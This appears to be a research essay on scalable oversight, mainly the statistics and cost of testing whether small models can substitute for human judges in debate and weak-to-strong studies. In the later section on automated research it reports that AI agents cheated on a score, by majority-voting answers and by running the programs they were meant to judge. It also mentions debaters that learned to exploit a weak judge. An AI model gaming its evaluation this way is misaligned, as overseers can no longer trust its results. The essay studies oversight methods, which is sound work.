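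Many of the questions companies ask human raters, such as which of two replies is more helpful, have no answer that everyone would accept. Carro and colleagues avoided such questions because a debate might change people's opinions without improving them. Michael and colleagues' judges could settle an ambiguous question by asking themselves what its author had in mind. Real supervisors can't do this, because the best answer to a user's ambiguous question depends on the user's situation and reasons for asking.

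Chew and colleagues distinguish tasks with one correct answer for everyone from tasks where each person may have their own, as may happen with hate speech. They give a statistical method for judging which description better fits a set of labels. If each person has their own correct answer, a majority vote doesn't produce an answer key, and accuracy and PGR have no clear meaning.

Researchers can still compare people and the small model on such tasks, for example by measuring how often the model's choices match people's, with the agreement between people as the benchmark. If two separate groups of people reach the same majority choice on 75% of reply pairs, a small model that matches either group on 73% is about as close to people as they are to one another. If the two groups agree on 95%, the same model is a poor substitute for people.

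Researchers can also measure a method's effect without an answer key. Suppose people are evenly split between two replies, and after a debate 65% of them prefer the first. If the small model's probability for that reply falls from 50% to 40%, the model is a poor predictor of how people respond, whichever reply is better.

Researchers can also use people's own considered judgements as the standard. Each person first chooses quickly, with or without a debate, then returns weeks later and studies the same pair for as long as they like. The researchers compare how often the quick choice matches the later one with and without a debate. They can score the small model against the same considered judgements. A debate could still mislead someone permanently, so the later session should include arguments or evidence that the debate left out.

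In a training study, people who supplied no labels can compare replies from a student trained on human labels and one trained on the small model's labels, without knowing which is which. If they prefer each student about half the time, over enough comparisons to detect a real difference, the small model's labels were about as good as the human labels for producing replies that people like. A student that had learned to flatter would also do well on this test, so the test can't establish that either student is more truthful.

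## How many people, questions and training runs are needed?

The *power* of a study is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With 500 judgements per method, the hypothetical study could probably show that debate helps people. But it would have little chance of showing whether debate helps a small model by the same amount, which is the purpose of a matched experiment.

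That depends on the human method effect minus the model method effect:

difference in effects = (people after debate − people alone) − (model after debate − model alone)

In the running example, the difference in effects is (78 − 62) − (60 − 55), or 11 points. Each of the four accuracies has its own chance error. If all four are equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance error) is twice that of a single accuracy.

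Some smaller tests measure agreement instead. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a model with each human annotator in turn and supports replacing people if the model does well enough against at least half of them. A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), often needs only about 100 items. But agreement is weak evidence about method effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) compared three models with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The similarity between a model's answers and people's was only weakly related to how well the model predicted the effect of an intervention, and choosing the most realistic model or prompt sometimes made the predictions worse.

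### Why 500 judgements per method are too few

Suppose debate raises people's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and the study has 500 independent judgements per method. The standard error of the method effect is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.03, or 3 points

An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 5.9 points. If the true effect is 10 points, about 92% of such studies will get a significant result.

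Independent judgements would require 1,000 people who answer one question each. It is more practical to have 50 people per method answer ten questions each, but one person's answers tend to resemble one another, because some people are better judges than others. The *design effect* is the factor by which this increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation between one person's answers

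With ten answers per group and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the design effect, which is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance, is 1.9. The 500 judgements then carry about as much information as 263 independent ones, so the standard error rises to 4.1 points and power falls to 68%.

Now suppose debate adds 10 points for people and 5 for the small model. Even if researchers knew the model's effect exactly, the human effect would have a standard error of 4.1 points, so the study would find a significant difference between the two effects only about 23% of the time.

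| Design, 500 judgements per method | Standard error of the human effect | Power to detect a 10-point human effect | Power to detect a 5-point difference from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, one answer each | 3.0 points | 92% | 38% |
| 100 people, ten answers each under one method | 4.1 points | 68% | 23% |
| 100 people, five answers each under both methods | 2.8 points | 94% | 42% |

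In the last design, a good judge raises the score under both methods, so differences in general skill cancel out. The figures assume that someone who is good at one method is equally good at the other. If the correlation between a person's skill at the two methods is only 0.5, the standard error is 3.2 points, which is still smaller than when each person uses only one method. Detecting the 5-point difference with 80% power would take about 1,270 judgements per method if each person uses both methods and skill carries over fully, or about 2,680 if each person uses only one.

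These numbers depend on the correlation, which researchers can measure in a pilot. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) asked people to rate the gender that a model's writing seemed to convey. In its pilot, the correlation between one person's ratings was only 0.011. The researchers then simulated 2,000 studies at each candidate sample size and chose 1,060 participants, the smallest number tested that gave the precision they wanted in at least 95% of simulations. If the correlation in the hypothetical study were also 0.011, ten answers per person would have a design effect of only 1.1. But judging debates tests skill, so the correlation could well be higher.

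### Questions are a sample too

The people and questions in a study represent other people and questions. People and questions are *crossed* when several people answer the same question and each person answers several questions. Recruiting more people averages out the differences between people, but not those between questions.

Suppose the benefit of debate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, because some debates clarify the issue and others mislead. However many people take part, the standard error of the average benefit can't fall below 30 divided by the square root of the number of questions. That minimum would be 4.4 points with the 47 questions that people judged in the hidden-story study, 3.0 with 100 questions and 1.3 with 500.

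When people and a small model judge the same debates, part of this variation may cancel out. If the model's benefit varies as much between questions as people's does, but the two are uncorrelated, the limit for the difference in effects is 1.9 points with 500 questions. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 0.8 points.

Researchers who ignore this variation commit what the psychologist Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with a thought experiment in which two researchers compare people's responses to nouns and verbs, each using a different fixed list of words. They reach opposite conclusions, and each result would hold up with new participants given the same list. Similarly, a difference between people and a small model on one set of debates might not appear on another.

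Standard power formulas don't cover crossed designs. For reaction-time studies, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people each responding to 40 items. For right-or-wrong answers, it is safer to simulate the planned study many times with assumed effects and count how often the planned test detects them.

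Questions can also come in groups, such as several about the same passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for this grouping made one benchmark's standard error three times as large, and another's only 10% larger. A hidden-passage study with five questions per story should therefore analyse each story's questions as a group.

### Thousands of calls to one model are still one supervisor

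Running a model again reduces the noise in its answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. Miller separates the two:

variance of accuracy = (variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n

In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. With 2,000 model answers in total, one answer to each of 2,000 questions gives a lower variance than four answers to each of 500.

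Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always gives its most probable answer, removes most of the variation between runs. But it also turns a 60% chance of being right into certain success and a 40% chance into certain failure, so scores vary more from question to question. In Miller's example, the total variance is the same as for a single answer at the ordinary temperature, and repeating each question no longer reduces it. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. In a matched experiment, the model should use whatever temperature it would use as a supervisor.

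Collecting more answers from one model doesn't show how other small models would respond. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that counting one model's repeated answers as separate participants makes the sample look larger than it is. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compared 172 people with more than 560 "participants" per model. Having that many "participants" makes the measurement of each model more precise but doesn't increase the number of kinds of supervisor tested. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave several models the same survey experiment. The models often reproduced the direction of human effects, but the size of the effects varied between models.

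The number of models needed depends on how much they differ. In the earlier example of five small models, debate added 5, 14, −3, 9 and 18 points. The average is 8.6, and the 95% confidence interval for small models in general runs from about −1.5 to 18.7, which includes both no effect and the human effect of 16. With 20 models that varied as much, the interval would be about 4 points either side of the average. Even a precise average would be a poor guide to one new model, whose effect could fall anywhere from −16 to 33 points based on the first five. These intervals assume that the models are independent, which is doubtful if they have similar training data.

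### Paired tests and mixed models

Comparing two methods on the same questions usually gives a more precise result than comparing them on different ones, because easy questions raise both scores. Suppose the small model answers all 500 questions with and without a debate:

| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 225 | 50 |
| Wrong alone | 75 | 150 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the questions on which the result changed:

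(75 − 50)² / (75 + 50) = 5.0, which gives p ≈ 0.025

Accuracy rises from 55% to 60% whether or not the analysis pairs the two scores by question, but pairing reduces the standard error from 3.1 percentage points to 2.2. Without pairing, p ≈ 0.11. If the model had instead corrected 175 wrong answers and changed 150 correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy would still rise by 5 points, but McNemar's test would give p ≈ 0.17, because with so many changed answers, a net gain of 25 could be due to chance.

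A paired test on people requires each person to answer the same question before and after the debate. This improves precision, but people may stick to their first answer. If different people answer with and without the debate, researchers can still pair the results by question. For each question, they calculate how much debate changed people's accuracy and subtract how much it changed the model's, then average these differences across questions. The standard error must also account for each person answering several questions.

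A *mixed model* estimates all the effects together. For right-or-wrong answers, it predicts the log-odds of being right, log(p / (1 − p)), from the method, the type of supervisor and their *interaction*, which is how much the method's effect differs between types of supervisor. It also includes terms for individual people and questions. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which compares people's and models' judgements about time, uses a mixed model to predict which of two scenarios a judge will choose, not whether the judge is right. The researchers gave each person and each model its own tendency to choose the experimental scenario and its own sensitivity to the order of presentation. They also let the tendency to choose the experimental scenario vary between question templates, separately for people and for models, and allowed the two sets of template effects to correlate. This mattered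 because the 6,684 pairs of scenarios came from only 115 templates.

Researchers should decide before the study whether to compare effects in percentage points or in log-odds, because the larger effect on one scale can be the smaller on the other. If people's accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and a model's rises from 85% to 92%, people gain more in points (10 against 7) but the model gains more in log-odds (0.71 against 0.41). This is likely whenever models start with much higher accuracy than people.

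### Showing that two effects are about the same

A non-significant difference between human supervisors and a model doesn't show that the model works as a proxy for them. A study with ten people would rarely find a significant difference between them and any model, so treating non-significance as evidence for the proxy claim would favor the smallest studies.

An *equivalence test* requires evidence that the effects match. Researchers choose a margin in advance, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter for their purpose. They conclude that the effects are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

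Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) point out in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that when the human and simulated estimates are independent, a simulation can pass an equivalence test only if the margin is larger than 1.645 times the standard error of the human effect. In the hypothetical study, with 50 people per method and a standard error of 4.1 points, the margin would have to be larger than 6.8 points. The study therefore can't establish equivalence within 5 points, however many times the model runs.

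Even if the two effects were exactly equal, the study would need about 1,390 human judgements per method for an 80% chance of passing. This assumes that each person uses both methods and that the model's effect is measured without error. If the model answers only 500 questions and its effect has a standard error of 2.2 points, the chance of passing falls to about 11%. With 2,000 questions, the chance is about 58%. The study therefore needs more questions as well as more people.

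A model that doesn't respond to the intervention can also pass if the effect on people is small. For example, if debate adds only 3 points for people, with a standard error of 1, a model that never changes its answers will pass a test with a 5-point margin. Shao and colleagues therefore check whether a prediction of no effect would also have passed. They reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments, using a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58, but a constant prediction of zero would also have passed on 42 of those. The other 16 are better evidence, since a simulation that didn't respond to the interventions would be expected to produce fewer than two such passes. In the hypothetical study, debate adds 16 points for people, so a model that didn't respond to debates would fail with a 5-point margin.

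Comparing which effects were significant in people and in models is not a good substitute. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects found in people. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the model results.

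### A power analysis that assumed large effects

Carro and colleagues calculated a sample size before their study of debates about science. They planned for ten groups (five conditions for each of two kinds of prior belief). They needed 200 people for 80% power to detect a "medium" effect (f = 0.25), and ended up with 507.

The measure f is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. It suits continuous scores but is harder to interpret for right-or-wrong answers. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard deviation of a single answer is about 50 percentage points, so for two groups of equal size, f = 0.25 corresponds to a difference of about 25 points, such as 50% against 75%. That is much larger than most effects of debate in this field.

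Their calculation was also for an interaction, which was not one of the paper's main comparisons. An interaction here means that the gap in accuracy between people with true and false beliefs differed between conditions. An interaction of f = 0.25 would mean that this gap was typically 25 points above or below its average. In the three conditions without group discussion, the gaps after the debate or consultancy were 24, 26 and 23 points, so there was almost no interaction. For accuracy, the paper mainly reports McNemar's tests of people before and after each debate and Fisher's exact tests (which compare proportions) between conditions.

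For those tests, the number of people in each condition matters more than the total of 507. With 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, the study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 8.9 points, the difference it observed. The true difference would have had to be about 21 points for the study to have 80% power.

The before-and-after test is stronger because it is paired. With 19 answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, it gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.028 in the paper after correction for multiple tests. But data from the 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate suggest that the true gain is 10 points. If so, a group of 92 had only about an even chance of a significant result, even without the correction. The observed gain would also have had to exceed 10 points to be significant, so a significant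 result from a group this small will usually overstate a true gain of 10 points.

One of the paper's conclusions relies on treating a non-significant difference as evidence that two results are equal. In another condition, people read a debate and then answered a question on a related subject. They were 0.8 points more accurate than people who answered the debated question, with an interval from 13.3 points lower to 15.0 points higher. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the interval includes a 13.3-point drop, which would erase most of the 16-point gain from debate.

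The paper's tests of individual models count repeated judgements of the same question as separate. Each model judged every debate twice, once with the arguments in each order, and the paper applied standard paired tests to all the judgements. GPT-5.2 changed 13 answers from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, which gives an uncorrected p ≈ 0.007. If its result never depended on the order, those 15 changes would come from only about eight questions, and seven improvements against one loss gives p ≈ 0.07. Carro and colleagues justify the standard tests on the grounds that judgements on the same topic had a correlation of at most 0.04. With 20 judgements per topic, however, even a correlation of 0.04 gives a design effect of 1.76 for an average accuracy.

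### Training runs

Training the same student twice on the same labels can give different results, because the order of the examples and some of the starting weights are random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a training recipe, changing only the random seed, the number that determines both. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

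Some of this variation may come from the test instead of the student. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an image classifier that averaged 94.42% accuracy but exceeded 95% with some seeds. The paper argues that these higher-scoring runs were hardly any better on new images, and that most of the variation came from the limited size of the test set. If the same holds for language-model students, a larger test set would help, but each supervisor needs more than one training run either way.

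Suppose a student's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Comparing the effect of method under human and model supervisors involves four students, one for each supervisor under each method. With one run per student, variation between runs alone gives the difference between the two effects a standard error of 4 points. With five runs per student, the standard error falls to 1.8. Five is a reasonable minimum, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes three seeds as the fewest that allow any estimate of this variation, and even then the estimate is imprecise.

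Smaller effects take more runs to detect. In the study by Sang and colleagues, background information improved the student by only 2.2 points. Detecting an improvement of that size with 80% power would take about 13 runs per student, assuming the same variation between runs. The full training version of the hypothetical study has four sets of supervisor labels, four matching sets with random errors and one set of correct labels. Training a student five times on each set takes 45 runs.

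Repeating the training doesn't show what would have happened with different people. A student trained five times on the same human labels learns the same people's mistakes each time. Researchers can divide the recruits into several groups, collect a full set of labels from each group and train separate students on each set. The differences between those students then include the effect of who supervised them, but every extra group adds to the cost.

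### Why PGR is uncertain when the gap is small

PGR combines the errors in three accuracies and then divides by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If the three errors are independent, its approximate standard error is

√(S² + PGR² × C² + (1 − PGR)² × W²) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where S, C and W are the standard errors of the student, the ceiling and the weak supervisor. The table assumes that each is 2 points.

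| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 90% | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 80% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 85% | 88% | 90% | 0.6 | 0.49 |

In the last row, the 95% interval for PGR would run from about −0.4 to 1.6, which is too wide to be of much use in judging how well the student did. Even that range is unreliable, because the 5-point gap has an interval from about −0.5 to 10.5. If the true gap could be zero, PGR has no meaningful upper or lower limit.

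The first two rows differ by 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.15, which is too uncertain to show a difference between the two supervisors. A matched experiment should therefore compare the students' accuracies directly and give PGR only as a secondary result. In practice the errors aren't independent, since researchers test all the models on the same questions. A *bootstrap* allows for this by drawing questions at random with replacement, recalculating PGR each time and measuring the spread of the results. For a training study, it should resample the training runs too.

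### What the labels cost

At ten minutes per judgement and £12 an hour, 1,000 judgements cost £2,000. The table leaves out recruitment fees, training, bonuses and answers that researchers have to discard.

| Purpose | Human judgements | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original hypothetical study | 1,000 | 167 | £2,000 |
| 80% power for a 5-point difference, each person using both methods | 2,540 | 423 | £5,100 |
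| The same, each person using one method | 5,370 | 895 | £10,700 |
| 10,000 training labels from non-experts | 10,000 | 1,667 | £20,000 |
| 10,000 training labels from experts at $100 an hour | 10,000 | 1,667 | $167,000 |

The training label costs are for only one method, so comparing experts' labels with and without debates would cost about $333,000. A study that only scores judgements is therefore much cheaper than one that trains students.

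Asking people for probabilities instead of single choices could reduce the number of people needed. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), 248 people gave probabilities for what small images might show. Classifiers trained on these labels from about six people per image performed about as well as those trained on single choices from 51. Each probability label took much longer to give, so the saving in money would be smaller than the 8.5-fold reduction in people. If each question gets only one label, asking for a probability makes that label more informative but doesn't reduce the number of people.

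### Using a few human answers to correct many model answers

*Prediction-powered inference* is a way to combine a small set of human answers with a large set of model answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It uses the questions that both people and the model answered to measure how far the model's answers are off, then corrects the model's average on the other questions. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

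λ × (model's average on the questions without human answers) + average of (human result − λ × model result) on the questions with both

The weight λ determines how much the model's answers count. At 0, the estimate is just the human average.

Suppose people judge 500 questions after a debate and are right on 78%. The small model is right on 62% of the same questions and on 60% of another 5,000. Treating the model's answers as human answers would give an estimate of 60%, which is wrong but has a very small standard error. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 60 + (78 − 62) = 76%. With λ = 0.2, it is 0.2 × 60 + (78 − 0.2 × 62) = 77.6%. For any fixed λ, the corrected estimate is right on average, even if the model is badly biased, as long as the 500 questions are a random sample of the same kind as the 5,000.

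The benefit depends on how well the model predicts which questions people get right. With the best λ and unlimited model answers, the effective number of human judgements is multiplied by at most 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between human and model results. If r is 0.7, 500 human judgements count as up to 980. If r is 0.18, as in the earlier example of unaided accuracy, they count as at most 517. A poorly chosen λ can widen the interval. With λ = 1 and r = 0.18, the interval in this example would be about 45% wider than with the human answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) describes a method for choosing λ from the data to avoid this.

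This method saves many human judgements only if the model's results closely follow people's. A matched experiment partly tests whether they do, so researchers can't assume beforehand that they will need very few people. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who count predictions as if they were real labels will overestimate their power and recruit too few people. A study planned for an r of 0.7 will be too small if r turns out to be 0.18.

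Each method also needs its own human answers. Suppose people score 62% without a debate and the model scores 55%, so researchers correct the model's scores by adding 7 points, both with and without debates. The model's 60% after debates then becomes 67%, but people actually score 78%. The researchers would estimate that debates raise human scores by 5 points, the same as the model's, when the real increase is 16 points. This happens because using one correction for both methods assumes that debates help people and the model equally.

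## Why have so few of these studies been run?

Few researchers have collected the human answers that these comparisons need. Some say they use model judges to save time and money. Other likely causes are ethics review, recruitment, the mix of skills required, how quickly companies replace models, and the small reward for checking a convenient substitute for human judges, but the evidence for these is indirect. One can also argue that matched studies aren't worth running.

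### How few there are

The related-work section of the 2026 paper by Carro and colleagues lists twelve earlier experiments on debate. Only two of them, one by Khan and colleagues and the other in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, appear to have scored both people and models as judges of the same questions. Carro and colleagues' own study brings the total to three. The three were published 16 months apart, in February 2024, June 2025 and October 2026.

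A looser count would include more studies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues together as experiments with human and model judges, but Michael's team used only human judges and Kenton's used only models. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) did compare people and models as judges of debate speeches, and found that some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. It measured agreement on the quality of speeches, so it can't show whether a supervision method helps people and models equally.

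No training study has compared human and model supervisors using a small model independent of the human labels and an answer key independent of both. Two studies, the preference experiments by Tao and Li and by Afzali and colleagues, make the comparison with small models that learned from human labels. Carro and colleagues name three papers that used debate to train models, two of them from 2026, but mention no comparison with human-judged training in any of them. In one of the three, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. The debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

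These counts are probably too low. Authors cite the work they know and consider relevant, companies may have run comparisons they never published, and a paper on another subject may include one in an appendix.

| Possible cause | What researchers have documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Slow iteration | Researchers at Google DeepMind gave this as their main reason for using model judges | That it also prevents a final test with people |
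| Ethics review and recruitment | How much work some studies took | That this work deters other researchers |
| Mix of skills | Large teams from several fields ran some studies | That smaller teams can't run them |
| Models replaced too soon | Other researchers were using newer models before a study came out | That researchers hold back for this reason |
| Little reward for validation | A major conference accepted a paper with only model judges | That researchers expect little credit for testing people |

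### Faster research with model judges

Google DeepMind's safety team has explained its use of model judges most directly. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reviewed the team's debate experiments, in which weak model judges often gained little from debates. Their impression was that the debaters argued quite well but the models were poor judges of the arguments. The team was therefore trying to train model judges to be better proxies for human judges, and planned to train the debaters afterwards.

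In an online reply to a question about this plan, a team member said the main reason for using weak model judges was that research went faster than with people. The team still expected to use human judges when aligning a model in practice. The team member could imagine using model judges for that too, but would first want significantly more validation of them.

Postponing that validation made the team's results harder to interpret. If a model judge does no better after a debate, either the debate contained little useful information or the judge failed to use it. Shah and colleagues suspected that the judge was at fault, but called this a qualitative impression. They could have tested it by having people judge a sample of the same debates. Training a model to imitate human judges doesn't remove the need for such tests, because the model may predict people's judgments well on familiar kinds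 of debate but badly under a new method.

### How fast research goes without human supervisors

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong research shows how much faster experiments can be when people don't have to supply labels. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. Each training run took less than two hours. Two researchers took seven days to reach the PGR of 0.23 mentioned earlier. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 agent-hours in total. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

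The two people in this comparison were researchers looking for a better training method, and they did not supervise the student. The same small model supplied the labels for them and for the agents, so the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is not evidence of whether people and small models are similar supervisors.

The agents' methods worked less well on other tasks. Anthropic applied the two best, which the agents had developed on chat preferences, to mathematics and code. One reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

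The improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, was only half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both say this tested the agents' best method. But the technical report by Wen and colleagues lists the method they tried on Sonnet 4 with a PGR of 0.78, so it was not the best method, which had reached 0.97. They tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences, which may explain the poor result.

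Fast research of this kind can produce methods that depend on a particular supervisor. The agents looked for anything that raised the score, and some cheated. One chose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, and another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts, but a legitimate method can also fail with a new supervisor. For example, one of the agents' methods keeps the half of the labels that best fit patterns in the student's internal activity, and had a PGR of 0.75. If people's mistakes follow such patterns too, this filter would keep many of them, and researchers can find out only by trying the method on human labels.

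Slow iteration explains the lack of judging studies better than the lack of training studies. Whenever researchers change the format of a debate, they need new human judgements. In a training study, they can reuse one set of human labels to test any number of training methods, at two hours or less per run. At the rates estimated earlier, 10,000 labels from non-experts would cost about as much as the Anthropic project. Slow iteration also doesn't explain why researchers who have developed a method with models don't test that one method with people.

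### Recruitment, ethics review and skills

Recruiting judges can take a lot of work. In the COVID-19 study, researchers screened 650 people to find 68 judges. They also found few datasets of expert-checked claims on which people strongly disagreed. The judging itself took less work, with 896 sessions of about 11 minutes each. That comes to 164 hours in total, or less than two and a half hours per judge.

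Carro and colleagues needed approval from a university ethics committee and informed consent from every participant. For the group discussions, they had to bring two to four people together online with a coordinator. A study that uses only models requires none of this. But neither paper says that ethics review or recruitment delayed the work, and psychologists regularly run studies with the same requirements. These requirements probably discourage machine-learning researchers who have never dealt with them, though no one has shown this.

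A matched study also needs people who can design experiments with human participants, check difficult questions, run or train models, and analyse the results. Author counts are weak evidence of this. The science-debate paper has 17 authors with 14 affiliations, including a neuroscience laboratory and a brain research institute, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which used only model judges, has three. But the model-only study by Kenton and colleagues had eleven. The flaws in the science-debate study are better evidence, because they suggest that even a large team can lack some of these skills. Its pay differed between conditions, its sample-size calculation assumed a "medium" effect that would be large for debate, and no specialist checked its answer key.

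### Models that go out of date

Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write their debates. Their paper came out in October 2026, after other researchers had published studies in April and May with the model's successor, Opus 4.6. A researcher might expect a reviewer to ask whether results with the older model still matter.

Results do change as models improve. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a stronger model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a second copy of that model criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in the three most capable of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The judges in those three pairings usually checked the critic's claims, while the other judges often just summarized them. gpt-oss-20B,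 one of the judges that debate didn't clearly help, checked the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing only from the proposer, but in 31% after a debate. A newer model of the same size might check more often and benefit more from debate.

New models are a reason to repeat the model half of a matched study, but they don't explain the lack of human data, because people's answers to a fixed set of debates stay useful for longer. Carro and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers can give the same debates to a new small model at little cost and compare its answers with the human ones. This won't work indefinitely, because newer debaters may argue differently and future models may train on the published debates.

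### Little reward for checking

Researchers can publish work on scalable oversight without testing people. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as "either a human or a trusted model", but all its judges are models. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, accepted the paper. Jiang, Chen and colleagues say that limited time and budget forced them to leave several extensions for later, but they don't list human judges among them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal don't mention human judges either in the next steps they plan in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about their own model-only study. Those steps are mathematics with detailed marking schemes, records of coding agents, long open-ended tasks and training with debate.

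The missing comparison matters for the method that Jiang and colleagues propose. Two stronger models discuss a question and may change their answers, instead of each defending a fixed one, and then a weaker judge decides. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% after a debate. But in one analysis, when the stronger models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the judge contributed almost nothing. Human judges might reject the agreed answer more often, but it isn't clear whether that would make them more accurate.

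The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With one pair of stronger models, the new method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was about 3 points better for stronger judges. A company choosing between the methods for its human reviewers would need to know which of these judges people resemble.

Researchers may also see little benefit in running the comparison. If the small model predicts people well, the study confirms what many papers already assume. If it doesn't, the study weakens those papers, possibly including the researchers' own, without offering a new method. This explanation is plausible, but none of these papers gives it. NeurIPS also accepted the matched study by Carro and colleagues, so such studies can succeed at major conferences.

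### The case against running them

A researcher could also decide that a matched study would teach them too little about future supervision. Participants supervise present-day models on questions with known answers, while future supervisors may have to oversee systems more capable than any person. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight methods divide a hard task into parts and assume that one person can judge each part correctly. In safety research, experts may disagree even about the parts, such as how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers. A matched experiment that needs an answer key excludes most such questions.

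On this view, a person today is also only a stand-in for a future supervisor. If the gap in ability between supervisor and student determines how well a method works, a small model could be the better stand-in, because it is clearly weaker than the model it supervises, while a person today often isn't.

Researchers can partly answer this by choosing tasks that people find hard, such as questions about a hidden text or a specialist subject. People also have traits that a small model may lack, such as a tendency to tire, and these will probably change more slowly than models. If a supervision method fails because people trust a confident adviser too easily, it may well fail for the same reason in ten years.

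How strong the objection is also depends on how far models' abilities will exceed their supervisors'. In the online discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a reader asked what would happen if the judge could never understand the debaters' concepts. A member of the team did not expect a gap that large if the judge had unlimited time and explanation, and wanted to align systems in stages to keep the gap relatively small. The reader replied that such gaps already exist between people. If development does go in small stages, present-day studies will be a better guide to each next stage than if models jump far ahead of their supervisors.

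Another objection is that matched studies take time away from developing new methods. But automated research is making new methods easier to produce. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, replacing proposing and testing ideas. If they are right, researchers will have many methods that work with small models and little evidence about which ones work with people.

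A simple calculation shows when a matched study is worth running. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that small-model results will predict results with future human supervisors. The researcher also thinks the small-model results have an 80% chance of matching results with people today if that prediction will hold, and a 50% chance if it won't. A match would then raise the researcher's estimate from 60% to 71%, and a mismatch would lower it to 38%.

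If today's tasks were unrelated to future supervision, the chance of a match would be the same in both cases, and neither result would change the estimate. People who disagree about the value of matched studies therefore disagree about how much those two chances differ. In this example, a mismatch changes the estimate twice as much as a match does.

A researcher who wants to rely on a small model after a mismatch needs a reason to expect it to do better later. For example, Gemma-3-4B got worse after debates largely because it followed the order of the arguments, and a newer model might not. Researchers can check this by giving the new model the same debates. Expecting future supervision to be different isn't enough, because the differences could just as easily make the small model a worse stand-in.
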